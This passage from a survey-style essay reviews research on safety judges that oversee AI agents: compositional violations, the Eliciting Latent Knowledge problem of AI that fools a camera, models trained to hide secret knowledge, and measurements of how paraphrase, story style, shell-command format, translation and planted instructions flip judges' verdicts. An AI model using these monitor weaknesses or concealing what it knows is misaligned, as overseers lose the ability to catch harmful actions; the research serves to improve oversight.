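Even a judge that knows everything about the current action can miss harm that depends on earlier ones. *Compositional Policy Violations* (Kurady, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that buys office supplies. It may spend up to $100 on a purchase without approval and up to $250 in a day. It makes three $90 purchases, each within the limit for a single purchase, but the total of $270 exceeds the daily limit.

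The third purchase can be identical to the first. A judge that sees only the purchase must then treat them alike, just as it must when identical requests come from two different worlds. Judging each purchase more accurately would not help, because no single purchase exceeds the limit.

Keeping a running total easily fixes this case. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) separates rules of this kind from those that need interpretation. A program with a reliable record and a trusted clock can check a daily cap on transfers exactly and enforce a rule against sending anything after the user has withdrawn permission. But a rule against emailing personal data to outsiders requires someone to decide what counts as personal data, and a model that makes this decision will sometimes be wrong.

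In other cases, a total is not enough to reveal the harm. Kurady and colleagues describe an insurer that requires a senior person to review any application with three or more significant problems. The software finds four in one application. One component corrects an address and closes the first problem, another removes an apparent duplicate, and a third classifies a discrepancy in floor area as too small to matter. Each decision is defensible and within the component's authority. The final check counts one remaining problem, so no senior person reviews the application.

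A judge that receives only the final count would have to recount from the original documents to detect the harm. The argument is conceptual and does not show how often such cases occur, but it explains why they can occur even when no component makes a mistake.

Sometimes the problem is a step that the agent skipped. *VIGIL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines a program that finds moving objects in video from a car. The program first estimates how the camera itself is moving, and the rules require the agent to check that estimate before anything else uses it. In the recorded run, the agent skipped this check. The final result later passed the agent's format check, even though it depended on the unverified estimate.

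VIGIL turns written rules into conditions on the whole sequence of actions, and a solver tests each new action against the record so far. On 152 labelled runs, it caught 95.8% of the violations, and 89.6% of its alarms were correct. Its F1 score, which combines these two measures, was 15.8 points higher than the best competing method's. But VIGIL records only the agent's tool calls, so it does not see what happens inside a script the agent runs.

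### Single actions against whole records

*Beyond Suspicious Steps* (He, Wang and Zhang, 2026) compares the two ways of judging on the same set of records. In some records, the agent gradually left its assigned task while using only ordinary tools. The paper measures performance by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen bad case gets a higher danger score than a randomly chosen good one. Guessing gives an AUC of 50%.

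They tried nine signals taken from single steps, such as a model's uncertainty about the next step, with three models each. The best of the 27 combinations reached 73.5%. They then had models score the whole record on whether the agent had kept to its role, pursued the user's goal, and had evidence for what it did. These scores reached 97.5% to 98.9%.

The wider view explains only part of the gain. One method uses a direct question about the agent's goal and the other measures uncertainty, and the direct question might reveal more even for a single step. The whole-record scores were also computed with hindsight. A version that runs alongside the agent did well too, with F1 scores above 93% on drift from the task when it used the two larger models. It had more trouble detecting agents that kept working after they had finished or only seemed to make progress, and its success with them depended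 on whether a finished task left visible signs.

A judge that does well on whole records may not do well on single actions, and vice versa. Zheng and colleagues tested the same judges on three sets of whole records and two sets of single actions.

| Judge | Accuracy on whole records | Accuracy on single actions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 83.0% | 81.3% |
| AgentDoG-Qwen3-4B | 74.1% | 52.5% |
| TS-Guard | 71.5% | 84.0% |

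AgentDoG is slightly better than TS-Guard on whole records but more than 30 points worse on single actions. A company that chose a judge by testing it on finished records could therefore end up with a poor one for checking actions before they run. The two columns do not show which task is harder, because the sets differ in difficulty.

Most of these tests also use short records. *AgentDoG2* (2026) reports that six earlier collections average between 1.5 and 7 tool calls per record, and introduces a set of 1,000 records that average 49. Over that many calls, an agent may rely on a permission that has since expired or forget to remove access it granted temporarily, and short records leave such failures largely untested.

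A judge of sequences has to recognise the danger before the damage occurs. Blocking the third purchase keeps the agent within its budget because the first two did no harm, but in other cases an early step causes the harm. *SafePred* (2026) warns that some of the worst failures begin with decisions that look harmless but create hidden dependencies or irreversible changes. For example, an agent might delete an old configuration file that a backup program needs once a month, and the backup might not fail until weeks after the judge approved the deletion.

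Some recent judges therefore try to predict the consequences of an action. *JANUS* (2026) trains a judge to anticipate delayed risks from an unfinished record, and reports fewer successful attacks on four benchmarks with little loss of useful work. But the judge has to understand consequences to predict them, and the agent may understand them better than the judge does.

### The diamond and the camera

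Suppose the agent that cleans up branches has worked out that an obscure program on the server erases the backups of any branch that disappears. The judge has the same files and the same command but lacks the agent's understanding of them. The natural response is to get that understanding from the agent.

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the nonprofit Alignment Research Center (ARC), describes this problem using an imaginary vault that protects a diamond. An AI controls the vault's many locks and machines. One part of the AI, the predictor, forecasts what the vault's camera will show after any sequence of actions. The AI searches through many sequences and picks one whose predicted video looks good to people.

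Some of these sequences are too complicated for a person to follow. One might stop a thief, while another might let the thief take the diamond and leave a picture of it in front of the camera. The predicted videos look the same, so a person who judges by the video approves both.

The predictor, however, has to represent the difference somewhere. If it correctly forecasts that the camera will show a diamond *because* someone will tamper with the camera, then its calculation includes the tampering. Such information, which the predictor uses but does not report, is its *latent knowledge*. Christiano and colleagues propose adding a *reporter*, a component that can access the predictor's calculations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" An honest reporter would make an excellent safety judge, because it would have all the information the predictor has.

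The reporter is hard to train because people can write correct answers only for situations they understand. The training examples therefore come from simple cases, and Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that could result.

The *direct translator* puts the predictor's calculation into human terms, so it reports that the diamond is gone whenever the calculation implies this. The *human simulator* answers with what a person would believe after watching the video.

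In the simple cases, people's beliefs are correct, so both reporters give the same answers. Training compares reporters only by their *loss*, a measure of how far their answers differ from the labels. The losses are equal here, so training does not favour the honest reporter. The reporters' answers differ only when a plan deceives people, and in those cases nobody can supply a correct label.

Mistakes in the labels make the problem worse, because training would then favour the reporter that repeats human errors. Suppose people label 1,000 scenes and get ten wrong because the camera view is misleading. The human simulator reproduces all 1,000 labels, including the wrong ones. The direct translator matches only 990 because it describes the other ten scenes correctly.

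The same concern applies to a safety judge trained on human verdicts. Its labels record which actions looked safe to people, so high agreement with them is not enough to tell whether the judge has learned what is safe or what people would approve.

### Why better labels may not be enough

The obvious improvement is to collect labels from people who know more. Christiano and colleagues consider several ways to do this, and for each one look for a case where it fails.

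One person could operate the vault and try to fool another. The operator knows what happened and can correctly label scenes that would deceive an observer. Training on these labels rules out a reporter that imitates an ordinary observer, but not one that imitates an extremely thorough observer who checks for every trick a human operator could think of. That reporter would get all the training examples right and still fail when the AI uses a trick no human could think of.

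AI assistants could help people label harder cases by teaching them more about the world. But training a neural network to predict something may take much less computation than explaining it in terms that people can follow. The network could then keep predicting things that people don't understand, even with that help.

People could also try to adopt the predictor's way of modelling the world, but the best model for prediction may not contain anything that corresponds to "diamond" or "robber". For example, a model made up entirely of particles might predict the video perfectly without identifying which particles are the diamond.

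More cameras would help in practice, and Christiano and colleagues recommend careful use of independent sensors. But they do not want to depend on these sensors, because a sufficiently capable system might find a plan that fools all of them.

The argument shows only that training on human labels might produce the human simulator. The predictor already has to understand the situation, so translating that understanding could be the simplest way to answer questions. Christiano and colleagues find this plausible, but they look for a method that works even in the worst case because a failure might become visible only after AI systems can outsmart people. Someone with more confidence in how neural networks generalise could reasonably worry less, but would need evidence beyond a good score on the labels.

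*ELK prize results*, from the Alignment Research Center's later contest for solutions, describes a proposal that uses a pair of worlds with identical videos, one with the diamond in place and one with a hacked camera. The human simulator relies on the video alone, so it has to give the same answer in both. Training could rule it out by rewarding reporters whose answers differ. Different answers would show that a reporter uses information beyond the video, but it might still not report that information truthfully.

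The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* describes a follow-up approach that examines how a prediction arises. Normally, a diamond appears in the prediction because the diamond is there. If the same prediction arises in an unusual way, the system could treat the plan as suspect without having to identify the trick.

### Progress in 2025 and 2026

Recent experiments show that language models often contain knowledge that their answers do not reveal, and that researchers can recover some of it. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025) trained three families of models to use a piece of information but deny having it. One model, for example, wrote replies that fitted a female user while denying that it knew the user's gender. An AI auditor then tried to uncover the secret using various techniques. Many worked better than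 simple baselines, and the most effective did not need access to the model's internals.

*MechELK* (2026) looks inside the model instead. It locates internal activity that seems to represent a fact, tests whether that activity influences the model's behaviour, and then uses it to reveal the fact. It identified hidden knowledge in 78.3% of the cases where the model's answer was wrong or evasive.

These results are useful for a safety judge because they show that a false answer need not end an inquiry. But researchers had planted the secrets in one experiment and needed to know which answers were wrong in the other. The vault is a harder problem because the plan depends on something that no person understands, and there is no answer key. A technique that recovers a user's gender may or may not recover a fact for which people have no concept.

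Other projects change how the model is trained. *Split Personality Training* (2026) gives a model a second persona that has access to the model's internal states and is meant to reveal what the model knows. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) trains a model under evaluators of varying quality and tells it which kind it is facing. In use, the model answers as if to an ideal evaluator. The hope is that it learns how answers change as evaluators improve and extends that pattern beyond the best evaluator available. If it extends the pattern incorrectly, people may be unable to tell, because they don't have an ideal evaluator's answers for comparison.

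Some of this work already applies to agents. *Agent Safety From Within* (2026) derives a danger score from a judge's internal states instead of its written verdict. This could help when those states reflect a danger that the verdict omits. But the method reads only the judge's internal states, not the agent's, so it cannot supply information that only the agent has.

Just as a judge can block every plan it cannot follow, developers can choose not to build systems that select incomprehensible plans. Christiano and colleagues worry that such systems may be very effective and that someone will build them despite the risk.

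## Small changes that reverse the verdict

A judge that has the rules, the facts and the full history can still give a verdict that depends on something irrelevant to the harm. The same deletion may pass or fail depending on whether the agent writes it as a structured tool call or as a shell command. The verdict may also depend on where in the policy the operator lists the exceptions.

### Features that usually go with harm

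A trained judge picks up whatever features of its training examples predict the labels. Some of these features are part of the harm, such as a target on a shared server, while others are only correlated with it. *Safer or Luckier?* (Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant, 2025) gives the example of apologies in chatbot answers. Chatbots often apologise when they refuse a dangerous request, so apologies are common in safe answers. If 80% of the safe answers in a test contain an apology, a judge that has only learned to spot apologies will agree well with human reviewers.

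Training does little to stop the judge from relying on such a feature, because the feature works on the training examples. The judge goes wrong when a change removes the feature but leaves the harm. Ordinary rewording can do this, because the training data contain only some of the many common ways to say the same thing.

Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant copied 4,606 chatbot answers, added an apology to each copy, and asked 11 language models which version was safer. The versions were otherwise identical, so the right response was a tie. On a scale from −100 (always prefers the original) to 100 (always prefers the apology), GPT-4 Turbo scored 97. Command R scored −49, a strong preference for the answers without the apology. Newer models have replaced all 11, but the experiment shows how much a judge can rely on a feature unrelated to harm.

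### The robustness margin

A judge's *robustness margin* on a case is the smallest change to the description that reverses the verdict while the action and its effects stay the same. Suppose a judge rates each deletion on two features, both from 0 to 1. The first, *x*, is how much of other people's work would be lost, and the second, *y*, is how alarming the command looks. The judge computes

score = 3*x* + 4*y*

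and blocks any action that scores 4.5 or more. Appearance has the larger weight because alarming commands were nearly always harmful in the training data.

| Proposed deletion | *x* | *y* | Score | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colleagues' current branches, fairly alarming command | 0.9 | 0.6 | 5.1 | Block |
| Colleagues' current branches, mild-looking command | 0.9 | 0.3 | 3.9 | Approve |
| User's own finished branches, very alarming command | 0 | 1.0 | 4.0 | Approve |

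In the first row, the verdict changes once *y* falls below 0.45, so the margin is 0.15. In the second row, *y* is below 0.45, so the deletion goes ahead and the colleagues lose their work. Lowering the threshold to 3.9 would block the second deletion, but also the third, which is harmless. No threshold gets all three right with the original weights. With 4*x* + *y*, the scores are 4.2, 3.9 and 1.0, and any threshold between 1.0 and 3.9 works.

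Real judges use far more than two features. Suppose 1,000 irrelevant features each have a weight of 0.01, and a rewording shifts each of them by 0.1. The score moves by 1 if the shifts all push it the same way, but typically by only about 0.03 if their directions are random, because they mostly cancel. Tests with ordinary rewording are therefore a poor guide to the worst case, which matters when an agent searches for the judge's errors.

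*What Can Be Enforced?* defines a margin for a whole judge as the largest rise in its miss rate that any change up to a given size could cause, so a smaller margin is better. If an operator will accept a 5% miss rate on a single decision and the rise cannot exceed 3 percentage points, the threshold must keep the miss rate on ordinary cases to 2%. The upper limit is hard to prove because testing particular changes only shows that the rise is at least as large as the one observed.

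### Style and wording

Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thy Judge*, measured how much style alone affects safety judges' verdicts. They had a language model rewrite 100 chatbot answers, half of them harmful, as bullet points, news reports and stories. New human labels for the rewritten answers matched the original labels almost perfectly. The story style had the largest effect on the four judges.

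| Judge | Misses, original | Misses, story | False blocks, original | False blocks, story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 12% | 36% | 22% | 14% |
| ShieldGemma | 50% | 70% | 10% | 4% |
| WildGuard | 2% | 12% | 12% | 6% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 4% | 2% | 12% | 18% |

Each percentage comes from only 50 answers, so the smaller differences could be due to chance. The HarmBench classifier's rise means it approved 12 more harmful answers. Bullet points slightly improved the accuracy of all four judges, so a judge's measured miss rate depends partly on the mix of styles in the test. When Eiras and colleagues tried to deceive the judges, one judge approved every harmful answer.

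A safety judge can give very different scores to two short refusals. *Guarding the Meaning* (Pinneri and Louizos, 2025) reports a judge that gave "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" a safety score of 0.98 and "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations" a score of 0.41. With a threshold of 0.5, the second refusal counts as unsafe.

Pinneri and Louizos also tested six open judges on paraphrased answers. Among answers that a judge had confidently rated unsafe, 36% to 75% had at least one paraphrase that it rated safe. Among answers it had confidently rated safe, fewer than 1% had a paraphrase that it rated unsafe. A small language model both wrote the paraphrases and checked that they kept the original meaning, so some may have softened a harmful answer.

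### The wording of the policy

Rewording the operator's safety policy can also change a judge's verdict. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) rewrote a policy without changing its meaning, and three human annotators had to agree that each version was equivalent. Four small commercial models then used the different versions to judge records of agents at work. For three of the models, moving the exceptions to a separate section at the front reversed between 6.4% and 9.1% of verdicts, beyond the changes that occurred when the same model judged the same text again.

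The judges did follow the policy's meaning. When Weng and colleagues replaced a strict policy with a lenient one, 32% to 71% of verdicts changed, almost all from unsafe to safe. But an operator who tidies up a policy document may also unintentionally change some verdicts.

Small changes to a judge's instructions can have a large effect on a published safety figure. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (Zhang, 2026) tested 12 versions of the instructions, all with the same definition of harm, using Claude Sonnet 4.6 to judge responses to 400 harmful requests. Depending on the version, Claude rated between 13.3% and 37.5% of DeepSeek V3's responses as harmful. Among versions that differed only in phrasing, the rate varied by up to 20.1 percentage points.

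Much of this variation was in copyright cases, where people also disagree about what counts as harm. The rate of "harmful" verdicts varied by 39.6 points for copyright, compared with 4.3 points for chemical and biological dangers. Zhang had no human labels to show which version was most accurate, but the experiment shows that a miss rate or harm rate describes a particular judge with particular instructions, and may not hold if someone rephrases them.

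Judges can also fail in the opposite way, by keeping their verdict when the definition of safety has changed. In *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) tested 13 judges with policies that departed from common ideas of harm. A policy might, for example, make requests about alcohol unsafe, as they would be in some countries. The judges mostly kept to the boundary they had learned in training. They were better at using new facts, and explanations of recent slang improved their F1 score by an average of 0.06.

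This seems to conflict with the large shifts that Weng and colleagues observed. One explanation is that instructions can change how strictly a judge treats familiar dangers more easily than they can teach it a new kind of danger. A company with unusual rules, such as a ban on deleting even worthless files during an audit, would need to test whether its judge applies them.

### The same action as code

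For agents, the variation that matters most may be how they write their actions. Many judges train on structured tool calls, which name a tool and list its inputs. Coding agents often do the same things with a line of Python or a shell command. *ToolRosetta* (Demirkiran and Ernstberger, 2026) used a program to convert recorded tool calls into Python and shell commands, and checked that the original call could be recovered exactly from each.

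Presenting actions as shell commands instead of tool calls barely changed the verdicts of general-purpose models. Gemini 3.8 Flash gave the same verdict in both formats on all 1,220 actions from AgentDojo, a test in which agents encounter planted instructions. Claude Sonnet 5, the default model for auto mode's judge, blocked 2.5 percentage points more of the safe actions as shell commands and missed one more of the 352 unsafe ones. Neither model's error rates changed by more than 3.4 percentage points in any comparison of the two formats.

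Four of the five judges built specifically for agents did much worse. On the AgentDojo actions, shell commands raised their false-block rates by 21 to 47 points. TS-Guard's rose from 7.8% to 29%, although it also caught somewhat more of the unsafe actions. The fifth, StepGuard, was almost unaffected. Three of the four affected judges normally assess whole records or plans and were already inaccurate on single actions, so their results are weaker evidence about judges designed for this task.

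A 40-line program that turns the command back into a tool call removes the problem completely for these conversions. It would not work on arbitrary code, which may contain loops, variables and calls to other programs.

The agent's explanation also affects the verdict. When Demirkiran and Ernstberger removed it, the share of safe AgentDojo actions that Claude Sonnet 5 blocked fell by 3.2 points, and the model caught as many unsafe actions as before. For AgentDoG, a purpose-built judge, the share of safe actions blocked rose by 11.9 points. Anthropic's decision to hide explanations from its judge may therefore suit some models better than others.

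### The same request in another language

*Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards* (Demirkiran and Ernstberger, 2026) kept the AgentDojo actions as they were and translated only the user's request. Translation changed few verdicts by the most capable models and moved their error rates by about one percentage point at most. Among nine judges with fewer than 13 billion parameters, translating the request into French changed an average of 1.5% of verdicts, and translating it into Amharic changed 4.4%, beyond the changes caused by trivial differences in spacing.

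Medium-sized models tended to block more safe actions after translation, while some small ones missed more unsafe actions. Nemotron Nano 9B's miss rate rose by 7.4 percentage points in Amharic. The effect on a single request can also be much larger than the average. Translating one request into Turkish raised the share of its actions that TS-Guard blocked from 12% to 92%.

Gemini 3.8 Flash was perfectly stable, whatever the language of the user's request, because it could detect the planted instructions in this test from the rest of the record. Demirkiran and Ernstberger also ran it without the request, and all 3,660 pairs of verdicts matched. These results don't show that Gemini would be stable when the request determines what the agent may do. On AgentHarm, a test in which users ask for harmful things, withholding the request raised Gemini's miss rate from 17% to 24%.

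### The same question twice

A judge can give different verdicts on identical input, even when its *temperature* is set to zero. Developers usually choose this setting, which makes the model pick the most probable next word every time. But servers process many users' requests together, and different groupings can cause tiny rounding differences in the model's calculations. Those differences can change the verdict when two verdicts are almost equally probable.

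In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) ran four judges ten times each on identical questions at temperature zero. The judges compared chatbot answers for quality, not safety. The share of verdicts that flipped ranged from 0.13% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 9.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Gemini 2.5 Pro flipped about 5% of its verdicts overall, but about 40% on the questions where its verdict ever changed. In Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant's safety tests, between 0% and 5.7% of verdicts changed when the judge was run again.

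Permission checks can be even less stable. Yang and colleagues obtained three sets of verdicts from Claude Code's judge on the same 24 out-of-scope actions, with the original requests each time. The judge missed 13 (54%), then 10 (42%), then 16 (67%), so at least six verdicts changed between the second and third runs. Most of these actions broke rules that the judge had not received, which probably left many of them close to its threshold.

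These flips affect a single action more than an average. In Ayyagari's study, Gemini's overall ranking of ten models hardly changed between runs, because errors in opposite directions largely cancelled out. But if a judge wrongly lets an agent delete a database, an opposite error on another action doesn't restore the data.

### From one kind of danger to another

Larger changes in the cases can reduce a judge's accuracy much more. In *What Can Be Enforced?*, Llama Guard 3, a classifier trained to recognise harmful content, caught 85% of the violations in a hand-picked set but only 54% of the instructions that AgentDojo's attackers try to make agents follow. Its false-block rates on the two sets were almost equal, at 9% and 10%, so a stricter threshold does not explain the difference.

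The second collection had only 35 attack instructions, so the 54% is imprecise. The instructions were short sentences without the agent's history or an actual tool call, and some look harmless out of context. Still, the same model missed 4% of the harmful answers that Eiras and colleagues used, 15% of the hand-picked violations and 46% of the attack instructions. A company that relied on the 4% figure when using Llama Guard to check agents would badly underestimate the risk.

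More capable models also lose accuracy when the type of danger changes. *ToolRosetta* reports results on AgentDojo, where the danger comes from planted instructions, and AgentHarm, where it comes from the user. All the actions below are in their original format.

| Judge | Misses, AgentDojo | Misses, AgentHarm | False blocks, AgentDojo | False blocks, AgentHarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 2% | 17% | 1% | 17% |
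| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1% | 11% | 8% | 28% |
| StepGuard | 1% | 17% | 4% | 32% |
| TS-Guard | 12% | 2% | 8% | 48% |

Both kinds of error increased for the first three judges, and moving a threshold cannot undo that. AgentHarm may contain harder cases or less consistent labels. Either way, an operator with only the AgentDojo figures would have had little warning of this. The same three judges handled the change to shell commands best, so stability under a change of format does not guarantee good performance in a new domain.

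### Replacing the judge

Developers regularly change a judge's model or instructions, and each change can introduce new errors, as Apollo Research found when it retested auto mode.

A more capable model can also fail in an unfamiliar way, as Claude Opus 5.5 did when it refused to respond in Claude Code's judge. When Yang and colleagues compared nine models, they added a setting that renamed one field of the second-stage format for Opus. Testing the new model's general ability would not have revealed this incompatibility.

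A ranking of judges under one policy may not hold under another. Of the four small models that Weng and colleagues tested, GPT-5.4-mini was the least sensitive to rewording under their first policy and the most sensitive under their second. The models also differed in which verdicts they changed. For any two models, both flipped on fewer than 20% of the cases where at least one did. Two judges with the same error rate can therefore err on different actions, so an operator who replaces one with the other has to test the new judge with the actual policy and the agent's actual command format.

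### Training against the failures

In 2022 Ziegler's team at Redwood Research tried to train such weaknesses out of its classifier, which was meant to reject any story continuation that introduced a new injury. With a strict threshold, the first version reduced the share of continuations that did so from about 2.4% to 0.003% on ordinary prompts, close to the smallest rate the team could measure.

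The team then used *adversarial training*. People searched for injurious passages that the classifier let through, and the team added these to the training data. Afterwards, testers took about twice as long to find a new failure. The time rose from 20 minutes to 44 without special software, and from 13 to 26 with it. But the extra training had not reduced the failure rate on randomly chosen text, and some of the passages that still got through described injuries blatantly. The team concluded that it had fallen well short of its goal.

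Defenders of judges can reply that this was a small classifier from 2022, and that more data and stronger models will close the gaps. Recent results largely support this reply for changes of wording and format. The strongest general models' verdicts hardly change when an agent writes its action as a shell command or a user writes in French. In Weng and colleagues' tests, the larger GPT-5.6 Sol changed its verdict no more often after a rewording than when the same input was repeated exactly.

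StepGuard has only 4 billion parameters, yet it handled shell commands about as well as the largest models, so size isn't the only thing that helps. Its training on examples with a shared history may have taught it to rely on the action itself. But with only five purpose-built judges to compare, Demirkiran and Ernstberger could not tell which property was responsible.

Pinneri and Louizos trained judges directly for consistency. They gave each judge several paraphrases of the same answer and penalised it for every score that differed from a single target for the group. Using the average score as the target made verdicts more stable but less accurate, and it pushed scores towards "safe", since a judge that approves everything is perfectly consistent. A more cautious target cut the average flip rate by between 45% and 81% and improved accuracy for five of the six judges.

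The benefits carried over only partly to styles not used in training, such as legal jargon and pirate talk. Llama Guard's flip rate fell from 58% to 37% on answers it had confidently rated unsafe, but rose from 6.5% to 10.0% on answers it had confidently rated safe. Granite Guardian, another of the judges, also flipped more often on confidently safe answers, with its rate rising from 18.9% to 26.9%. Like Redwood's classifier, these judges improved most on the kinds of variation they had trained on.

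Another option is to combine judges, since different models fail on different cases. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant formed a panel of three models, choosing two because they had opposite biases about answer order. The panel was more reliable than its members, but apologies and answer order still influenced its verdicts.

Stronger models have made less progress on the other two problems. GPT-5.6 Sol still gave different verdicts in 6.3% of comparisons between identical runs, a higher rate than three of the four smaller models. Gemini 3.8 Flash changed no AgentDojo verdicts when the commands changed format, but the share of unsafe actions it missed rose from 2% to 17% when the danger came from the user.

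## Error rates over many decisions

Even a judge with stable error rates can let through a lot of harm. An agent may propose thousands of actions a day, almost all of them harmless, but one wrong approval can destroy a database. The total harm depends on both of the judge's error rates, how often the agent proposes something dangerous, and whether errors tend to fall on the same actions.

### The trade-off curve

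A judge's ROC curve shows the trade-off between its miss rate and its false-block rate across all possible thresholds. The operator chooses a point on the curve by setting the threshold.

Suppose a judge of branch deletions has only one clue, the name attached to the branch.

| Name on the branch | Share of dangerous deletions | Share of safe deletions | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A colleague's | 60% | 1% | 60 |
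| None | 30% | 9% | 3.3 |
| The user's | 10% | 90% | 0.11 |

If the judge blocks only deletions of colleagues' branches, it misses 40% of the dangerous deletions and blocks 1% of the safe ones. If it also blocks all deletions of unnamed branches, both rates are 10%. If it instead adds only a random half of the unnamed-branch deletions, it misses 25% of the dangerous deletions and blocks 5.5% of the safe ones.

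The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a statistical result from 1933, shows that the judge can't do better with this clue. The best rule blocks the cases with the highest ratio first. Any other order blocks more safe deletions for the same miss rate. For example, blocking deletions of colleagues' branches and the user's own would still miss 30% of the dangerous deletions while blocking 91% of the safe ones. *What Can Be Enforced?*, a July 2026 paper by Shawn Ray, applies the lemma to safety judges. The best rules for a given set of information form a curve of false-block rates against miss rates, and no rule or combination of judges using the same information can have fewer false blocks at the same miss rate.

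New information can improve the curve itself. If the judge could look up who owns each unnamed branch, and ownership separated the dangerous deletions from the safe ones, it would miss 10% of the dangerous deletions and wrongly block only 1% of the safe ones.

Real judges often fall short of the best trade-off curve, so a stronger model may reduce both kinds of error without any new information. But many apparent improvements only move a judge along its existing curve, reducing one kind of error while increasing the other. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) tested five kinds of remedy, including extra votes and reworded instructions, on judges that overlooked omissions in clinical notes. All five moved the judges along the same weak curve. In contrast, Yang and colleagues reduced both error rates by stating the limits of the user's permission, which gave the judge a rule it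 had lacked.

AUC, the usual summary of such a curve, averages over all thresholds, but an operator uses only one. Ray found three judges with nearly equal AUCs whose curves clearly differed at low false-block rates. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues compared classifiers that detect requests for help with biological weapons. They measured performance only at false-block rates between 0.1% and 10%, because a classifier with a higher rate is of little use in a product.

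### One dangerous action in a thousand

In Anthropic's March tests, auto mode had a miss rate of 17% and a false-block rate of 0.4%. Suppose an agent with such a judge proposes 100,000 actions, of which 100 are dangerous. The judge blocks 83 of the dangerous actions and about 400 of the safe ones, so about 83% of its blocks are false. If only ten of the actions were dangerous, about 98% of the blocks would be false.

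The two rates come from different datasets, so a judge may not have both rates on the same stream of actions. The share of dangerous actions is also an assumption.

Many false blocks can still be a good bargain if misses cost enough. If *p* is the probability that an action is dangerous, blocking it is worthwhile when

*p* × cost of a miss > (1 − *p*) × cost of a false block

In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) treats letting through one of the worst actions as 50 times as bad as a false alarm. With that weighting, the judge should stop any action with more than about a 2% chance of being that dangerous, and most of the actions it stops may well be safe.

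Turan tested a judge based on Claude Haiku, a small Anthropic model, on 125 coding actions chosen to be difficult. To catch every unsafe action, the judge had to flag nearly all the safe ones too. Given how heavily the test weighted misses, the best policy was to send almost everything to a person. A lower weight would change that result, and the labels reflect one person's judgement, but the test shows that a judge may be able to decide little on its own when the cases are hard.

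### How misses add up

If each dangerous attempt has an independent 17% chance of passing, the judge catches ten in a row with a probability of 0.83<sup>10</sup>, or about 16%. The chance of at least one miss is therefore 84%. For an agent that makes *H* proposals, each with a probability *q* of being dangerous, and a judge with miss rate *m*, the chance is

1 − (1 − *qm*)<sup>*H*</sup>

With one dangerous action in 1,000, a 17% miss rate gives an 82% chance of at least one miss over 10,000 proposals.

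This calculation assumes that the judge's errors are independent, and the true figure can be higher or lower. If the agent submits the same command ten times and the judge always gives the same verdict, the chance of a miss stays at 17%. If the agent changes the command after every block, it may be almost certain to get one past the judge.

A cruder limit does not require errors to be independent. The chance of at least one miss is at most the number of dangerous attempts multiplied by the miss rate. For ten attempts at a 17% miss rate, the limit is 170%, which is uninformative because no probability can exceed 100%. At a miss rate of 0.01%, the limit is 0.1%, so a judge with a very low miss rate can offer useful assurance even when its errors are related.

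### Testing for rare catastrophes

The acceptable miss rate depends on the harm. Suppose a company's agents try 1,000 times a year to delete a temporary file that somebody still needs. If the judge misses 17% of these attempts, the company loses 170 files a year, which is annoying but bearable. If each attempt would instead erase all customer records and their backups, a single miss could ruin the company. To keep the yearly chance of any miss below 1%, the judge would need a miss rate of about one in 100,000.

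Confirming such a low miss rate requires a very large test. If the true miss rate is *m*, the chance of seeing no misses in *n* independent dangerous cases is (1 − *m*)<sup>*n*</sup>. When *m* is 3/*n*, this chance is about 5%. A test with no misses therefore shows, with 95% confidence, that the miss rate is below about 3/*n*.

| Miss rate to establish | Dangerous test cases needed, with no misses |
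|---|---|
| 1% | 300 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 |
| 0.001% | 300,000 |

One miss raises the limit to about 4.7/*n*, so the test would need over 50% more cases to establish the same limit. Even if auto mode had caught all 52 overeager actions in Anthropic's test, its true miss rate could still have been nearly 6%.

Developers can generate 300,000 artificial disasters to test a judge, but near copies of a few scenarios provide much less evidence than independent cases. The cases must also resemble the dangers the judge will face in use, and real catastrophes are too rare to supply many examples. A judge can also score well overall while missing the worst cases. If ten of 1,000 dangerous test cases are catastrophic, a judge that misses only those ten has a miss rate of 1%.

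### A threshold with a guarantee

*Conformal calibration* is a way to choose a threshold with a mathematical guarantee about misses. The operator collects *n* dangerous actions, has the judge score how dangerous each one is, and sorts the scores from lowest to highest. For a target miss rate δ, the threshold is the score at position (*n* + 1)δ, rounded down. The judge then blocks every action with that score or higher.

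With 99 examples and a target of 5%, the threshold is the fifth-lowest score. Ignoring ties, a new dangerous action's score is equally likely to land in any of the 100 places before, between and after the 99 scores. The judge misses the action only if its score lands in one of the five places below the threshold, which has a probability of 5%.

This reasoning requires *exchangeability*, which means that the new dangerous action must be statistically interchangeable with the examples, as if drawn from the same pool. A new tool, an unfamiliar group of users, or an agent that searches for the judge's weaknesses can break this assumption. Ray found that deliberate deception raised the miss rates of eight of 11 judges.

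The guarantee covers the average miss rate over possible sets of examples and new dangerous actions. An operator with an unlucky set of examples may have a higher miss rate than the target. The judge may also miss every instance of one rare kind of danger and still meet the target overall. The method doesn't limit false blocks.

With too few examples, the position rounds down to zero, and the judge can meet the target only by blocking everything. A 5% target requires at least 19 dangerous examples. Ray tested the method on 23 judges with 35 dangerous instructions, using about half to set each threshold and the rest to check it. At the 5% target, every judge blocked everything. At a 10% target, the small open model Gemma-2-9B missed 1% of the dangerous instructions but blocked 78% of the safe ones.

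Long tasks need still more examples. To keep the chance of any miss in a 25-step task below 5%, the simplest method is to divide the 5% evenly among the steps. This allows a miss rate of 0.2% per step, which requires at least 499 dangerous examples. The operator can calibrate on complete tasks instead, but then those tasks have to be exchangeable. A miss rate of one in 100,000 would require at least 99,999 examples, so calibration does not remove the need for large tests when errors could be catastrophic.

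### When a block changes the next proposal

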